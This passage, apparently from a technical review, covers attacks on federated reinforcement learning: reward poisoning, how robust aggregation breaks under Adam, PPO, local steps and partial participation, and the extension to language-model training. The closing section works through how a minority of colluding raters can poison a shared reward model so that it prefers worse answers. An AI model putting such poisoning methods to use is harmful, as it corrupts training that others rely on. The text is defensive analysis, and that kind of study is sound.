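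The protection is weakest in early rounds, when the estimates are noisy and the steps are longest. If attackers then drive the policy into a region with almost no reward, honest agents may see too little reward to bring it back. Comparing an attack that starts in round 1 with one that starts halfway through would show how much this matters. Fang and colleagues ran that comparison for other rules, none of which uses a running average of each agent's updates.

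### Poisoned rewards

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who corrupt training with false rewards. They formulate the attack as an optimisation problem and apply it to policy gradient methods and to actor-critic methods, in which agents also learn a value estimate called a critic. For actor-critic training, the attack uses one private and one public critic. Ma et al. prove that the attack can strictly reduce the federation's objective. In experiments on Gym tasks of varying difficulty, it consistently lowered performance, and the comparison included robust training methods.

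The proof does not conflict with the convergence theorems, because those theorems allow harm up to the corruption term and a strict reduction may be small. If the attacker falsifies rewards only for a minority of agents, the Byzantine model covers the attack but may greatly overstate the attacker's power.

In the two-action problem at p = 0.5, an honest agent's update averages 0.25. An agent whose rewards are swapped, so that B appears to pay 1 and A appears to pay 0, sends −0.25 on average. If three of ten agents have swapped rewards, the plain average is 0.10. Learning slows by 60 per cent but still moves in the right direction, whereas a single Byzantine agent could reverse the step.

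The difference disappears if false rewards can be arbitrarily large. If the three agents receive a reward of 3 for action B, their updates average −0.75 and the plain average becomes −0.05. A program on each device that rejects rewards outside the known range would prevent this, as long as the attacker cannot alter the program.

The theorems for FedPG-BR and Res-NHARPG do not cover the actor-critic version, because both algorithms estimate gradients from observed rewards, without a learned critic. A critic introduces bias that changes as it learns, and a proof would have to bound how much attackers can influence that bias.

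### What deep training adds

Fan and colleagues' experiments use Adam, while the theorem assumes plain gradient steps. A robust rule limits how far attackers can shift the combined gradient, which also limits how far they can shift a plain step. It doesn't limit their effect on an Adam step in the same way, because Adam rescales each parameter's step so that parameters with tiny gradients move about as far as those with large ones.

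Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 and 1,000 others have gradients of 0.001. Attackers shift every coordinate by −0.002, so their shift is only 6 per cent as long as the true gradient. A plain gradient step loses 0.4 per cent of its expected improvement. With Adam, after many such rounds, all 1,001 parameters move by roughly the same distance, but 1,000 of them move the wrong way, and their losses cancel the gain from the first. A theorem for Adam would need to limit the attackers' effect on each coordinate relative to that coordinate's gradient.

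Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used deep method that takes several steps on one batch of experience. It stops rewarding changes once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. In the two-action problem with a baseline of 0.5, PPO's gradient vanishes when p has risen from 0.5 to just above 0.6, although the true gradient is still 0.24. The proofs for FedPG-BR, ByzPG and Res-NHARPG all rely on unbiased gradient estimates, so none carries over directly to PPO. PPO's limit also applies only to agents that run it, so an attacker can still send any vector.

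Many federated systems save communication by letting each agent take several local steps before it reports. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude this, and their agents send gradients computed at the server's policy. Local steps could make the system more or less robust. If the steps are very small, ten local steps on batches of B trajectories are almost the same as one step on a batch of 10B. The spread among honest agents' updates, relative to the useful change, then falls by a factor of about three. With larger steps, the agents' policies drift apart, and each agent collects data with a different policy. A robustness proof for local steps would have to show that the reduction in spread outweighs the effect of this drift.

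Partial participation can break the assumption that attackers are a minority in every round. A server with many agents often contacts only a random sample in each round, and attackers who are a minority overall may make up half or more of that sample. If 30 of 100 agents are attackers and the server samples ten per round, at least half of the sample is malicious in about 14 per cent of rounds. Over 300 rounds this happens about 42 times, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a useful step in any of those rounds. If the server samples 50 agents instead, it happens in fewer than one round in 10,000.

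Partial participation also complicates momentum. If an agent misses 20 rounds, its momentum estimate is for an old policy, and in Res-NHARPG it would have to correct that estimate for all the server's steps since then. The noise in a correction grows with the distance between the old and current policies, so a single correction for all those steps would be noisier than the proof allows.

The attacks tested so far try to lower the overall reward. Fang and colleagues leave to future work targeted attacks, which change the policy's behaviour only in chosen situations. Convergence theorems give little protection against targeted attacks, as the earlier delivery robot example showed, and certificates for single actions hold only against the few attackers that the vote margins allow.

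### Recent work and language models

Newer methods still have these gaps. The 2026 theorem for SecApp relies on the same strict assumption about noise as FedPG-BR, and Zheng and Chen's 2026 attack damaged even ensembles with an honest majority in every group.

Training language models with reinforcement learning raises the same questions when contributors are untrusted. The model is the agent, each action is a word or part of a word, and the reward often comes once, at the end of an answer. *FedRLHF*, a framework for learning from human feedback while leaving that feedback with users, has a convergence theorem, but the theorem assumes that users follow the protocol.

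One minor obstacle to a theorem under attack is that training on answers often uses no discounting, which makes every constant that contains 1/(1−γ) infinite. A proof can replace these constants with finite ones if answers have limited length and one final reward. For example, if each answer has 1,000 actions, and rewards, scores and score derivatives are at most 1, the smoothness constant would be at most 2,000.

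The number of parameters is a much larger obstacle. The number of trajectories that Res-NHARPG's theorem requires grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the parameter count, so a model with a billion parameters would add a factor of 10³⁶. The Fisher condition also fails for such a model.

If contributors supply the ratings used to train a shared reward model, attackers can poison that model. Suppose honest raters approve of one kind of answer 45 per cent of the time and of another kind 40 per cent of the time. If ten of 100 raters always reject the first and approve the second, the approval rates become 40.5 and 46 per cent. The reward model then scores the worse kind of answer higher, and even honest agents that use it compute gradients of the wrong objective. A robust rule for combining those gradients cannot help, because the honest updates all agree. The defence would have to act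 earlier, when the system combines the ratings, where even honest raters disagree with one another.
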